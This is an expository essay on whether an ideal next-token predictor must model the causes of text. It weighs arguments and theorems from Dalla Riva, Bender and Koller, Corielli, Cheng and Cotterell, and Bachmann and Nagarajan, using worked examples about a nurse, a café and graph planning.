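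The nurse's conversation shows how quickly returns can diminish. A predictor that ignores her three possible remarks, about breakfast, glasses and the food, has an average loss of 0.965 bits on her reply. Taking account of whether she makes the first remark reduces the loss to 0.774, the second to 0.661 and the third to 0.582. The gains are 0.191, 0.113 and 0.079 bits, though each step presumably takes about the same effort. If a gain must be at least 0.1 bits to justify that effort, the predictor should take account of only the first two remarks.

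This reply limits the first view without refuting it. Even the predictor that stops after two remarks estimates the patient's condition, so it represents a cause, though less accurately than the text allows. The reply does undermine the idea that a network reconstructs the whole situation behind each sentence. How much it reconstructs would depend on how many bits each further detail saves.

### A penalty for confusing states of the world

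Dalla Riva gives the most precise version of the view. It builds on his result about predictors that confuse several states of the world. A model's encoding sorts the states into groups and treats all the states in a group alike. If the model then makes the best use of the group it has identified, its average loss is

best loss = H(next | prefix, state) + I(next; state | prefix, group)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the state. The second is the penalty for merging states, which is the extra information that someone lacks if they know only the group. For a predictor that has no hints about the nurse's patient and merges "improved" with "not improved", the terms are again 0.359 and 0.605 bits.

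To avoid any penalty, the model must distinguish all states that lead to different training text, but it may merge the rest. Suppose the patient is equally likely to be in the bed by the window or the one by the door, and the bed makes no difference to anything the nurse says. An encoding that tracks both her condition and her bed carries 1.971 bits, while one that tracks only her condition carries 0.971 bits and predicts equally well. Dalla Riva proves that the simplest encoding without a penalty is always like the second one, preserving every distinction that affects the training text and no others. This supports the first view, but a perfect predictor only has to model the part of the world that shows up in text.

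The theorem needs another assumption before it can apply to a language model. The encoding takes the state itself as input, so the first term is the floor for a predictor that is given the state, like the full predictor. A language model receives only text, so Dalla Riva assumes that each state comes with a passage of textual evidence, which goes into the prompt. If two states come with the same passage, no network can distinguish them, and the penalty remains.

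Fixed weights also limit which states a model can tell apart. If it gives the same output for two states after every possible prompt, no prompt will make it distinguish them. Letting the model write out intermediate steps can help it use a distinction that its weights already support, but it can't create a missing one. According to Dalla Riva, that requires further training.

So far, any distinction that improves prediction is worth keeping, however small the improvement. Dalla Riva then adds a penalty for complexity, equal to a number β multiplied by the entropy of the groups. Splitting a group in two is then worthwhile exactly when the gain in prediction exceeds β times the extra entropy. With β = 0.5, separating the patient's two conditions gains 0.605 bits and adds a penalty of 0.485, so the split is worthwhile. Separating holidays from ordinary days for the shopkeeper gains only 0.19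 bits and adds a penalty of 0.23, so a model with this penalty would merge them and always give "open" a probability of 95 percent. Actual training doesn't minimize this formula, and Dalla Riva presents it as a simple model of a preference for simplicity.

If real networks behave at all like this, the first distinctions they lose should be those that improve prediction least. Dalla Riva suspects that these include whether a proof is valid, whether code is correct, and whether a long text is consistent, because such properties often have only a weak effect on any single next token. The same applies to the murderer's identity in Sutskever's example. These are the cases where we would most like a predictor to model what produced the text.

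Dalla Riva tested the theory on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In some of the experiments, the "states of the world" were languages. He used translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, so the same content appeared in up to ten languages, and a predictor could do better by recognizing the language. When he computed the quantities directly from the texts, the excess loss matched the predicted penalty exactly, which mainly confirms that he calculated correctly, since the formula is a theorem.

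The trained networks are more informative. Networks trained on English, French and German had a higher loss on Italian and Finnish, and an even higher loss on the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered text in an unknown script. The networks also disagreed with one another more as the text became less familiar. This fits the theory's claim that the training loss does not determine how a model handles distinctions that never mattered in training. But almost any account of machine learning would predict that models do worse on unfamiliar languages.

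The experiments on brackets come closest to the question of hidden structure. In the programming language Lisp, every opening bracket needs a closing one, and expressions nest inside each other. Dalla Riva trained networks to predict the next token of Lisp code, deleting the brackets from some of the code and varying the share that kept them. The code had no labels showing whether its brackets were balanced. He then measured how much better each network predicted real code than the same code with its brackets shuffled.

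| Share of code with brackets in training | Advantage of real code over shuffled code |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 |

So a network that had seen brackets in a tenth of its code had more than half the sensitivity of one that had seen them throughout. In a companion experiment, Dalla Riva added a token to each piece of code, labelling it as balanced or unbalanced. The loss on that token fell from 25.6 for networks that had never seen such labels to 0.19 for networks trained entirely on labelled code. He notes that this version gives away the answer during training, so the unlabelled one matters more.

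Even the unlabelled version doesn't settle what the networks learned. Shuffling the brackets breaks the nesting, but it also puts closing brackets in front of function names, where they hardly ever occur in real Lisp. A network could detect this from the neighbouring characters without counting open brackets. Ruling that out would require code in which every short stretch looks normal but the brackets don't balance overall.

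Dalla Riva also simulated competition between training recipes that used different shares of bracketed code. Recipes whose networks did better on the evaluation left more descendants, and over 25 generations the average share of bracketed code rose from 0.47 to 0.89. He suggests that because developers keep and build on models that do well on benchmarks, selection between models could favour distinctions that next-token prediction alone hardly rewards. He regards this as a hypothesis about commercial models, since the assumptions are much more plausible for his simulated populations than for a real market.

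### Reading entailment off an ideal language model

A sceptic may say that learning to balance brackets is still learning about form, since brackets are part of the text. Entailment is a harder test because it depends on meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I own a poodle" entails "I own a dog". Ordinary text doesn't come with labels for entailment, and it isn't obvious that entailment can be inferred from the probabilities of sentences.

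In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that a perfect next-word predictor can be used to work out whether one sentence entails another. The proof relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers try to be truthful and informative without being long-winded. In the mathematical version, speakers weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. After "I own a poodle", saying "I own a dog" takes effort and tells the listener nothing new, just as saying "I own a dog" a second time would.

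This gives a test that uses only probabilities. Let x and y be sentences, and compare how often a speaker who has just said x adds y with how often the speaker stops there. Sentence x entails y exactly when that ratio is the same as it would be after y itself:

p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

Suppose that after saying "I own a dog", people repeat it once for every 10,000 times they stop. If they add "I own a dog" after "I own a poodle" at the same rate, the poodle sentence entails the dog sentence. If they add it after "I own a cat" once for every 100 times they stop, the cat sentence does not entail it, because the listener has learned about a second animal.

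Anyone who could query the ideal text-only predictor could get all four of these probabilities and use them to determine which sentences entail which, without ever seeing a dog. The information comes from what people leave out, so text carries it without stating it. Merrill and colleagues trained a language model on artificial text from simulated speakers of this kind and found that they could recover entailment from its predictions.

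Real speakers are more redundant than the theory assumes. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar test on actual language models and natural sentences. Across many datasets and models, the test identified entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly. However, high scores indicated entailment, whereas the theory predicted low ones because redundant continuations should be relatively unlikely.

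They traced the problem to the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. People often repeat themselves or follow a statement with something it already implies, for example to explain it or draw a conclusion. "She owns a poodle, so she has a dog" is a normal sentence. A flawless predictor of human text would reproduce this habit, so a better language model wouldn't fix the original test.

The result still supports the first view, because these models' probabilities reflect a relation between meanings that nobody labelled in ordinary text. The support is weaker than the theorem seemed to offer, since the researchers needed examples with known answers to find out which direction the test works in. Someone with only the model's probabilities and the original theory would have interpreted the probabilities backwards.

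## The second view: text leaves out too much

According to the second view, training on text can at best produce the ideal text-only predictor. More text and larger networks bring a model closer to it, but not to the full predictor, because the missing information has to come from the input. People who hold this view can accept that networks model some of the causes of text, but they object that text leaves many of those causes undetermined and that readers can't tell a fluent guess from knowledge by the text alone.

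The debate began with a stronger claim, that a system trained only on text can't even learn what words mean.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and the intent behind it, which concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and understanding the sentence means getting from the words to that wish. Training data made up only of form doesn't include the intent, so they conclude that the system can't learn how the two are related.

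In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. It has never seen the things the messages are about and couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

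Bender and Koller think the octopus would pass for B in small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" occur in the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" It sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here. They put a similar plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

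Proponents of this view also cite how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television didn't pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person who interacted with them but not from recordings. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because television has pictures as well as words. If television isn't enough for children, what they lack is interaction rather than something to see. A network that learns German grammar from text alone is also already doing something those children did not.

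Bender and Koller call the messages a projection of the speakers' intentions, the same metaphor Sutskever used three years later. Sutskever expects a good enough learner to work back from the projection to its source, but Bender and Koller call this hopeless for a learner that can't test its guesses about what people intend.

The bear is not the best example for the second view, though. B isn't on A's island either, and has received the same message as the octopus. B's advantage is past experience with sticks and animals, and a large corpus could carry much of that, because people write about both. A better example would be A asking what B can see from the beach this morning. B can look and answer, but the octopus has to make something up, however many messages it has read.

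### Replies to the octopus

Julian Michael, a researcher in language processing, sorted through the replies in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). One reply is that the argument "meaning isn't in the data, so nobody can learn it from the data" would rule out too much, since statisticians often recover variables that they never observed. A learner given the daily takings of a beach kiosk could find that there are two types of day, and which days belong to each, without knowing that people call one of them sunny. Someone would then only have to supply the label. Michael cautions that the learner in such examples starts with the assumption that a small number of hidden states produced the data, which is already a lot to know.

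Michael's own example is about colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of these look like. It comes ashore, and A shows it examples of the two ends of each scale. It can now point to something lavender, although nobody has shown it anything by that name. Michael asks when it learned the word, and the only answer he can give is "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender agreed in a conference chat that such a toehold, combined with the structure of language, could in principle take a learner a long way. That leaves open how small the toehold can be.

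Text may leave out very little in the case of computer code. Bender and Koller had imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and argued that it could not learn to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the expected result for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted this but replied that the model's developers would have to equip it to recognize and interpret the tests. Michael thinks next-token prediction meets this requirement. If a test gives a function and an input, and the next token is the expected result, then predicting that token amounts to running the function. But he adds that programmers choose which cases to test, and a learner may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of the language.

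Bender and Koller also argued that simple arithmetic was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 appeared the same year, and the blogger Gwern Branwen reported that it got their arithmetic questions right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. This part of their paper failed as a forecast almost at once. Bender replied that the octopus was only meant to show what the input lacks, not to serve as a benchmark. Michael agrees that it works better as an illustration, since recalling published advice on wildlife is a much smaller achievement than devising a plan for a situation nobody has described.

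A year later, Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues concluded in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that scepticism about what future models could understand might be premature. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not achieve understanding, though it wasn't obvious to them that the models could. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) contains a proof that supports the sceptics. As Cheng and Cotterell summarize it, for some possible languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text and an oracle that supplies some semantic information can't work out which expressions mean the same thing. The meaning of an expression in these languages depends on context, and how far English resembles them is a separate question.

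The replies are strong for knowledge that all speakers share but weak for particular facts. The octopus learns what lavender is from its toehold on the beach, but back underwater it still would not know whether A's shirt is lavender.

### When the prefix is enough

Corielli sets aside the question of what meaning is and asks when a prediction from text can be trusted in a particular case. He takes this up in *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (May 2026), to which *The Need for an External Observer* is a companion. The prefix has to be sufficient, which means that for someone who has it, the hidden circumstances make no further difference to the next token:

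p(next | prefix, Z) = p(next | prefix)

The missing information is then zero, though in practice nearly zero is good enough.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the", which is about as sufficient as a prefix can be. The next word is almost certainly "sun", whoever is writing and wherever they are. "My sister's name is" is far from sufficient. Corielli calls the condition local because it can hold at one point in a document and fail a few words later. In a letter that starts "Dear Sir or", the next word is "Madam", but after "I am writing to", the next word depends on what has happened to the writer.

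A corpus mixes many kinds of text, such as court transcripts, recipes and satire, and each has its own patterns. A predictor first has to recognize which kind it is dealing with. Only then does it matter whether knowing the circumstances behind the text would improve a prediction based on the preceding words. A trial transcript that has reached the words "We find the defendant" is easy to recognize, but the next word depends on what the jury decided in private. Unlike a detective novelist, a court stenographer doesn't have to include enough clues to work out the answer. Satire is more likely to be misidentified in the first place, because a good parody of a news report can match a real one for several sentences.

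Time also complicates prediction, because the frequencies in an archive reflect how likely a continuation is now only if the process that produced the archive has stayed the same. (Such a process is called ergodic, meaning that the frequencies in one long record match its underlying probabilities.) In texts from the past century, many different names follow "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". Without a date in the prefix, the ideal text-only predictor has to spread its probability over those names.

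Corielli considers code a favourable case, although Bender and Koller had chosen it as an unfavourable one. Their imaginary corpus contained only programs, but a programmer's working files also include tests, error messages, documentation and the output of earlier runs, which record much of what the next line depends on. A compiler or a test can then check the result without relying on the model's probabilities. The code may still be wrong, because the customer may have wanted something that isn't in any of those files.

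### Putting circumstances into the prefix

If the prefix leaves out too much, the obvious remedy is to add to it. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the model's input. With tools, the model can request a calculation, a database query or a measurement and continue from the result. Corielli sees both as ways of turning hidden circumstances into text. A tool can do more than a search if it can access something nobody has written down, as a thermometer does, or carry out a procedure the model could only imitate.

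*AGR* (2026), a paper on document search, expresses the benefit as a formula. The model in question writes out a document's identifier token by token and can call search tools along the way. The gain from a tool's observation, in bits saved on the right token, is roughly

gain = log₂ [ p(observation | prefix, right token) / p(observation | prefix) ]

An observation saves one bit if it is twice as probable when the right token comes next as it is overall. It saves nothing if it is equally probable whatever comes next, so a tool that repeats what the prefix already implies is useless. The paper also proves that choosing tools to suit each prefix works at least as well as using the same tools for every prefix.

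Retrieval can fail even when it finds text on the right subject. Suppose someone asks how a particular patient is, and a search returns three good articles about her illness. The articles may change the predictor's probabilities a little, because they include recovery rates. But the answer depends on her chart, and without it the predictor may produce a more detailed answer that isn't much more likely to be right.

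Corielli distinguishes between having information in the input and having learned to use it. If the chart reads "status: amber-2" and only the staff of this ward use that code, they can tell the patient's condition from it but the model can't. In his account, a prompt selects among ways of responding that the model has already learned and doesn't add new ones. That sounds more restrictive than it needs to be. Someone could add to the prompt that amber-2 means "improving", and a model that has learned to apply definitions could then use the code without having seen it in training.

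Corielli also mentions how missing circumstances could affect later models. A reply that a model generates in the nurse's place contains far less information about the patient than her own reply would. If enough generated replies end up in a future corpus, the next model learns from text less closely tied to the facts.

### An ideal predictor that is confidently wrong

Corielli's sequence is simple enough to work out by hand. It switches between strictly alternating tokens and fair coin tosses. Each regime tends to last for a while, and the current one is hidden from the predictor.

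If the regimes were equally likely at the outset and never changed, every further alternation would double the odds of the alternating regime. Three of them would bring its probability to 0.89, and four to 0.94. Take a prefix that makes it 0.9. The ideal text-only predictor then gives the alternating token a probability of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The entropy of this prediction is 0.286 bits. Suppose the tokens are in fact coin tosses, with a true entropy of 1 bit. The predictor is then far more confident than it should be, even though it has made the best possible use of the text. Corielli calls the difference in entropy the "sufficiency gap" and the misplaced confidence "false authority".

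Making the predictor less confident about every token doesn't solve this. Programs that generate text have a setting called temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. At a temperature of 2, the 0.95 becomes 0.81. That is closer to the correct probability if the tokens are coin tosses, but if they alternate, the program now picks the wrong token 19 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

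A report from outside can help. Suppose it names the regime and is right with probability γ, whichever regime is in force. If it says "coin", the probability of the alternating regime drops from 0.9 to

(1 − γ) × 0.9 / [(1 − γ) × 0.9 + γ × 0.1]

As with the patient's chart, the report reverses the odds only if γ is greater than 0.9. At γ = 0.95, the alternating regime has a probability of 0.32 and the alternating token has a probability of 0.66, which is still above the correct 0.5.

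| Reliability of the report | Probability of the alternating token after "coin" | Missing information, averaged over both regimes |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.95 | 0.186 bits |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.137 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.090 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.054 bits |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

The averages in the last column, which Corielli doesn't calculate, make the threshold look less important. Reports become useful as soon as they are better than chance. A report that is right 80 percent of the time doesn't reverse the odds, but it removes about a quarter of the missing information.

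The averages also put the main theorem in perspective, because it describes only the unlucky case. There, the predictor's expected log loss is 2.20 bits where the full predictor's is 1 bit, so the missing circumstance costs it 1.20 bits. But after a prefix that justifies a probability of 0.9, the tokens really do alternate nine times out of ten, and then the cost is only 0.07 bits. The weighted average is 0.186 bits. (These are the shopkeeper's numbers again, with ordinary days as the alternating regime and holidays as the coin.)

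The text-only predictor is overconfident in the coin cases, but on average it is less confident than the full predictor. In nine cases out of ten it is too cautious, since it gives 95 percent to something certain. Its average entropy is 0.286 bits, compared with 0.1 for the full predictor. It is also calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives 95 percent happen 95 percent of the time. Corielli says that a model can be calibrated to patterns in text and still be miscalibrated to the state of the world. For the ideal predictor, that is true only if we look at the coin cases by themselves, and nobody can identify those from the text alone.

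Still, much of the worry about false authority remains. A person who asks about one patient gets a single answer, not the average over many, and if this is the unlucky case, nothing in the answer shows it. A probability of 0.95 can also have different origins. It could come from a loaded coin that lands this way 95 percent of the time, in which case there is nothing further to find out, or from a strict rule that probably applies, in which case one phone call might settle the matter. The predictor's probabilities for longer sequences do differ between the two. If the regime stays the same, ten more alternations in a row have a probability of 90 percent with the probable rule and 60 percent with the loaded coin. So an ideal text-only predictor could recognize that a lot depends on a hidden circumstance, but it couldn't tell how that circumstance had turned out.

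The predictor also stays calibrated only while the mix of cases stays the same. If people mainly consult it when something seems odd, coin tosses might make up half of the cases, and the token it gives 95 percent would then come up only 75 percent of the time. A wrong dose also does more harm than a wrong word in a poem. Corielli concludes that where errors have serious consequences, decisions should rest on an external check, such as a person, a database, a measurement or another model with different evidence. The calculation supports this advice if the check has access to information that the prefix lacks. A second model that reads only the same text would be missing the same information as the ideal predictor.

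### Recovering what a speaker means

Cheng and Cotterell derived a limit for utterances, which, unlike binary sequences, have a speaker. The limit follows from a model of communication, illustrated with the builder's "Slab!", in which the listener infers the meaning from the utterance and the context shared with the speaker. "Context" means everything apart from the current utterance, including the setting, the earlier conversation and the speaker's identity.

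"The usual, please" is a case where identity does nearly all the work. Every regular customer of a café says the same words, and a barista who recognizes the customer knows which drink to make. Write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context. The uncertainty for someone who has only the words then splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is small, because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the information the context adds to the words. This term has the same form as the missing information, with the speaker's meaning in place of the next token and a single utterance in place of the prefix. If the regulars' usual orders are spread evenly over six drinks, the left side is 2.58 bits, and all of it comes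 from the context.

The theorem turns this uncertainty into a maximum success rate. Suppose there are k possible meanings and a system guesses the right one from the words with probability p. Finding out whether a guess was right provides at most H₂(p) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. If the guess was wrong, identifying the right meaning among the other k − 1 takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits more. These two pieces of information would settle the meaning, so the uncertainty can't have been greater than their sum:

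H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(k − 1)

For the café, k is 6, and the right side reaches 2.58 bits only if p is exactly one sixth. A system given only those three words can't do better than a random guess among the six drinks, however much it is trained. The theorem covers any representation computed from the utterance, including that of a perfect learner with infinite data. For continuous meanings such as shades of colour, Cheng and Cotterell prove a similar limit on the chance of coming within a chosen distance of the right meaning.

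Some of the assumptions are simplifications, such as that speaker and listener share the same context, which real ones often don't, and that the listener can't ask what the speaker meant. The restriction to a single utterance matters most for language models, because a long prefix already contains part of C. If the same customer ordered a flat white earlier in the transcript, the system can do much better than one in six. Cheng and Cotterell suggest extending the work to richer contexts like this.

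They tested the limit on invented languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. A symbol and its context together always determined the meaning. They varied how much the symbols revealed without the context, and small networks given only the symbols became more accurate as that amount increased. For real language they used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one describes the target, for example as "Darkish red", so that the other can click on it. The six language models received only the description, and the researchers used a small network to try to recover the colour from the models' internal activity. They calculated that this could get reasonably close to the right colour at most 70 percent of the time, and every model stayed below that limit. The human listeners had an easier task, because the context left them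 only three colours to choose from.

When results fall below a proven limit, as with Dalla Riva's predicted penalties, they mostly confirm that the researchers calculated the limit correctly. How close the models come to the limit is more interesting, but this is hard to judge from the headline numbers in the experiment with dropped Mandarin pronouns. The simple rule's 85 percent and the limit of about 93 percent include the four fifths of subtitles that contained the pronoun. In the remaining fifth, the rule is correct about 26 percent of the time and the limit is about 66 percent, and the models closed hardly any of that large gap.

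The limit may also be too low. Cheng and Cotterell count thirteen possible forms of an utterance, one for each of twelve pronouns and one for none. If they calculated the 93 percent from these forms, they did not account for the other words in the subtitle, which can help. For example, someone who says "Have any chewing gum?" more likely means "you" than "I". Three of the six models had also learned from images and did not do noticeably better, which is unsurprising because they received the subtitles without the pictures from the programme.

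### How much of the context can be inferred

Advocates of the first view can accept these theorems and reply that context leaves traces in text. People reveal where they live by how they spell, what work they do by what they take for granted, and how they feel by how long they take to get to the point. A predictor that picks up on these traces recovers part of the context without being given it.

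The theorem about hidden concepts in *I Predict Therefore I Am* supports this reply, and it holds even when different concepts can produce the same text. Under the paper's assumptions, the network therefore infers as much as the text allows, but it cannot determine a circumstance that the text leaves open.

How far that is depends on how much information the traces carry together. In the nurse's conversation, knowing the patient's condition is worth 0.605 bits, and taking account of all three possible remarks gains 0.383 of those bits, or 63 percent. A longer conversation with more such hints would get closer. A longer conversation makes no difference when a circumstance leaves no trace, as with B's view from the beach or the states of the world that Dalla Riva calls linguistically equivalent. Neither view has a theorem that determines which of these cases is typical of ordinary text, so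 we have to measure how much information is missing.

The missing information can be small even when there is a large gap in what a predictor knows. Suppose the hospital tells its nurses to answer every enquiry with "She is resting." Anyone who knows this rule can predict each word of the reply with certainty. The patient's health no longer affects the reply, so the prefix is sufficient by Corielli's condition and the missing information is zero. The ideal text-only predictor is then as accurate as the full predictor, but it doesn't know how the patient is unless something earlier in the conversation gave a hint.

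## The third view: the ideal says little about trained networks

People who hold the third view doubt that we can learn much about an actual network from facts about an ideal predictor. They can accept that an ideal text-only predictor would have to model the causes of text and would also lack a good deal of information. But we can't infer which method a particular network uses from the best possible score on its task. Many procedures predict text fairly well, and training leads to one that small adjustments to the weights can reach, which need not be the one a perfect predictor would use.

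### The best score and the direction of training

One critic who commented on Yudkowsky's post about predictors agreed that predicting the internet has no upper limit of difficulty, but denied that this shows anything about what future GPTs will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and success would pay extremely well, but the size of the reward doesn't show how good they are at it. The critic argued that a network, like a brain, has limited resources, which should go where they reduce prediction errors most. Modelling a writer's habitual mistakes may be worth the effort, but modelling random ones usually wouldn't be.

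Another commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a program trained on this game wins a third of the time, as it would by playing at random, we learn nothing interesting about the program from the difficulty of perfect play.

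Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to refute the idea that human ability limits what a predictor can learn, and his critics accepted that. But his examples don't show that training will take a network past the human level. That would also require the small changes along the way to lower the loss.

The first steps toward a skill often barely lower a network's loss, even when the complete skill may lower it a lot, because log loss rewards weak hints very little. Suppose the next token is one of two that are equally likely, and the network discovers a hint that is right 60 percent of the time. Using it lowers the expected loss on that token by 0.029 bits. A hint that is right 51 percent of the time lowers it by only 0.0003 bits, so a tenth of the advantage over chance gives about a hundredth of the reduction. Yudkowsky's list of hashes is an extreme case, since a half-finished method for reversing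 a good hash function predicts no better than chance.

A commenter in the discussion also asked where a network's ability comes from. The network might predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it might reach the outcome by predicting how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the network's ability consists of copying useful steps that people wrote down. A perfect predictor would have little need for such steps. But the commenter expected AI to transform the economy long before any network came close to perfection, so which method matters more would remain an empirical question.

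### Rare distinctions and limited computation

A trained network can fall short of the ideal text-only predictor because it may not learn a distinction that barely affects the average loss. Predicting a token may also take more computation than the network can do, or the network may learn a shortcut that works during training but fails later.

The murderer's identity in a detective novel was an example of a distinction that barely affects the loss. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a purer case, a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until all the columns are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet every move it suggests is legal unless some column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, 99.3 percent of possible boards have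 no full column.

The same paper contains a theorem that seems to favour the first view. If a world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model that gets the set of possible next tokens exactly right after every valid sequence has recovered everything those rules allow. This doesn't carry over to trained networks, because a network can predict almost perfectly without having a nearly correct model of the world. In the seven-column game, a model can be right on 99 percent of boards without having recovered any of the game's rules.

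Limited computation causes a different kind of shortfall. In principle, predicting one token at a time is as powerful as composing whole documents, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this equivalence leaves out the computation required. Their example is the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", which is easy to compose and hard to continue for the same reason as Yudkowsky's list of primes. Trying one prime after another could take about 20,000 divisions. A network gets more computation if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. In pretraining, however, it has to predict the answer wherever the author put it, and many authors leave out the steps.

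### A planning task that training makes harder

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was actually watching his trainer, who unintentionally signaled when to stop. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can produce the same kind of cheating, because the network receives the correct beginning of each answer while it learns to predict the rest.

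They tested this on a simple planning task. Several arms lead outward from a central point, and the network has to find the path from the centre to the end of one of them. The prefix lists all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. Suppose the start is 7 and the goal is 60, and the connections are these:

7→31, 31→88, 88→12, 7→54, 54→3, 3→60

The answer is 7, 54, 3, 60. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 3 leads to 60, only 54 leads to 3, and only 7 leads to 54. The prefix contains everything needed to find the answer, so the ideal text-only predictor has a loss of zero.

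In training, however, the network's input already includes the correct 54 when it predicts the next number. It can then look up the only connection that starts with 54, without using the goal. The same shortcut works for every later number, so only the choice between 31 and 54 requires looking ahead. With five arms and four numbers after the start, a network that uses the shortcut and gives the five possible first numbers equal probability has a loss of 2.32 bits on the first number and zero on the other three.

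Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one already pretrained on text, and a Mamba network, which has a different design, on 200,000 examples of each layout. The networks learned to reproduce all the training answers. On new graphs with the same layout, they found the right path about as often as they would by picking an arm at random, which is 50 percent of the time with two arms and 20 percent with five. To check for the trick, the researchers started the answer with a randomly chosen number. In nearly all settings, the networks followed the arm that began with that number to its end almost 100 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

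Once a network has learned the trick, only training on the first number can still lead it to learn to plan. To get that number right, it has to chain several backward lookups, and if one of them is wrong, the result is probably wrong too. Training gives no credit for the lookups it got right. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to find the right chain grows exponentially with the chain's length. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to try.

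Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the networks had to write the path backwards, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task. For the other change, the researchers replaced the correct answers in the input with meaningless placeholders, which made the trick impossible. In most settings, the networks then couldn't fit the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), which re-examines the task, notes that this method did not work consistently but still counts it as evidence that having the correct answers in the input causes the problem. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) compares further training objectives on the same graphs.

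This failure is different from the familiar problem of accumulating errors. If a network makes a mistake on 1 percent of tokens, 87 percent of its 200-token answers will contain at least one. But such a network still predicts well from a correct prefix, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could repair the answers. In the planning task, the network fails at the first number, so there is no good plan for backtracking to recover. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that the network then has to continue from its own wrong choice, a situation that did not occur in its training.

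The experiment is strong evidence that training can miss a solution that the network can represent and can learn when the text is in another order. It is weaker evidence about planning in general, because the networks were small and had to answer immediately. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite results showing that tasks with many steps become learnable when the training text spells out the steps before the answer. They also conjecture that a network trained on novels might learn to resolve a conflict from the backstory without learning to plan the backstory in advance.

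### A theorem in favour of next-token training

A theorem by Cao and Vempala seems to point the other way. It concerns checkers, which are programs that read a prefix and the next k tokens and raise an alarm if something looks wrong, such as a grammatical error or an incorrect calculation. A checker's advantage is the difference between how often it raises an alarm for generated text and for real text, averaged over all positions in a document. Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing next-token loss is enough to produce a network against which no checker of limited size has more than a small advantage.

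The proof turns a successful checker into a way to improve the network. If a checker has an advantage a, one can build a slightly larger network that makes the suspicious continuations less probable. Its loss per token is then lower by at least

a² / 4k

Suppose a checker raises an alarm for 15 percent of generated 100-token passages and 5 percent of real ones. Its advantage is the difference, 0.1, so a slightly larger network can lower the loss by at least 0.000025 nats, or 0.000036 bits, per token. If no slightly larger network lowers the loss by that much, no checker of this kind has an advantage above 0.1. The developers can establish this without knowing what the checkers would look for. The loss can fall by a fixed amount only a limited number of times, so if the developers pick the network's size at random from a wide enough range, they have at least a 90 percent chance of choosing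 one for which the guarantee holds.

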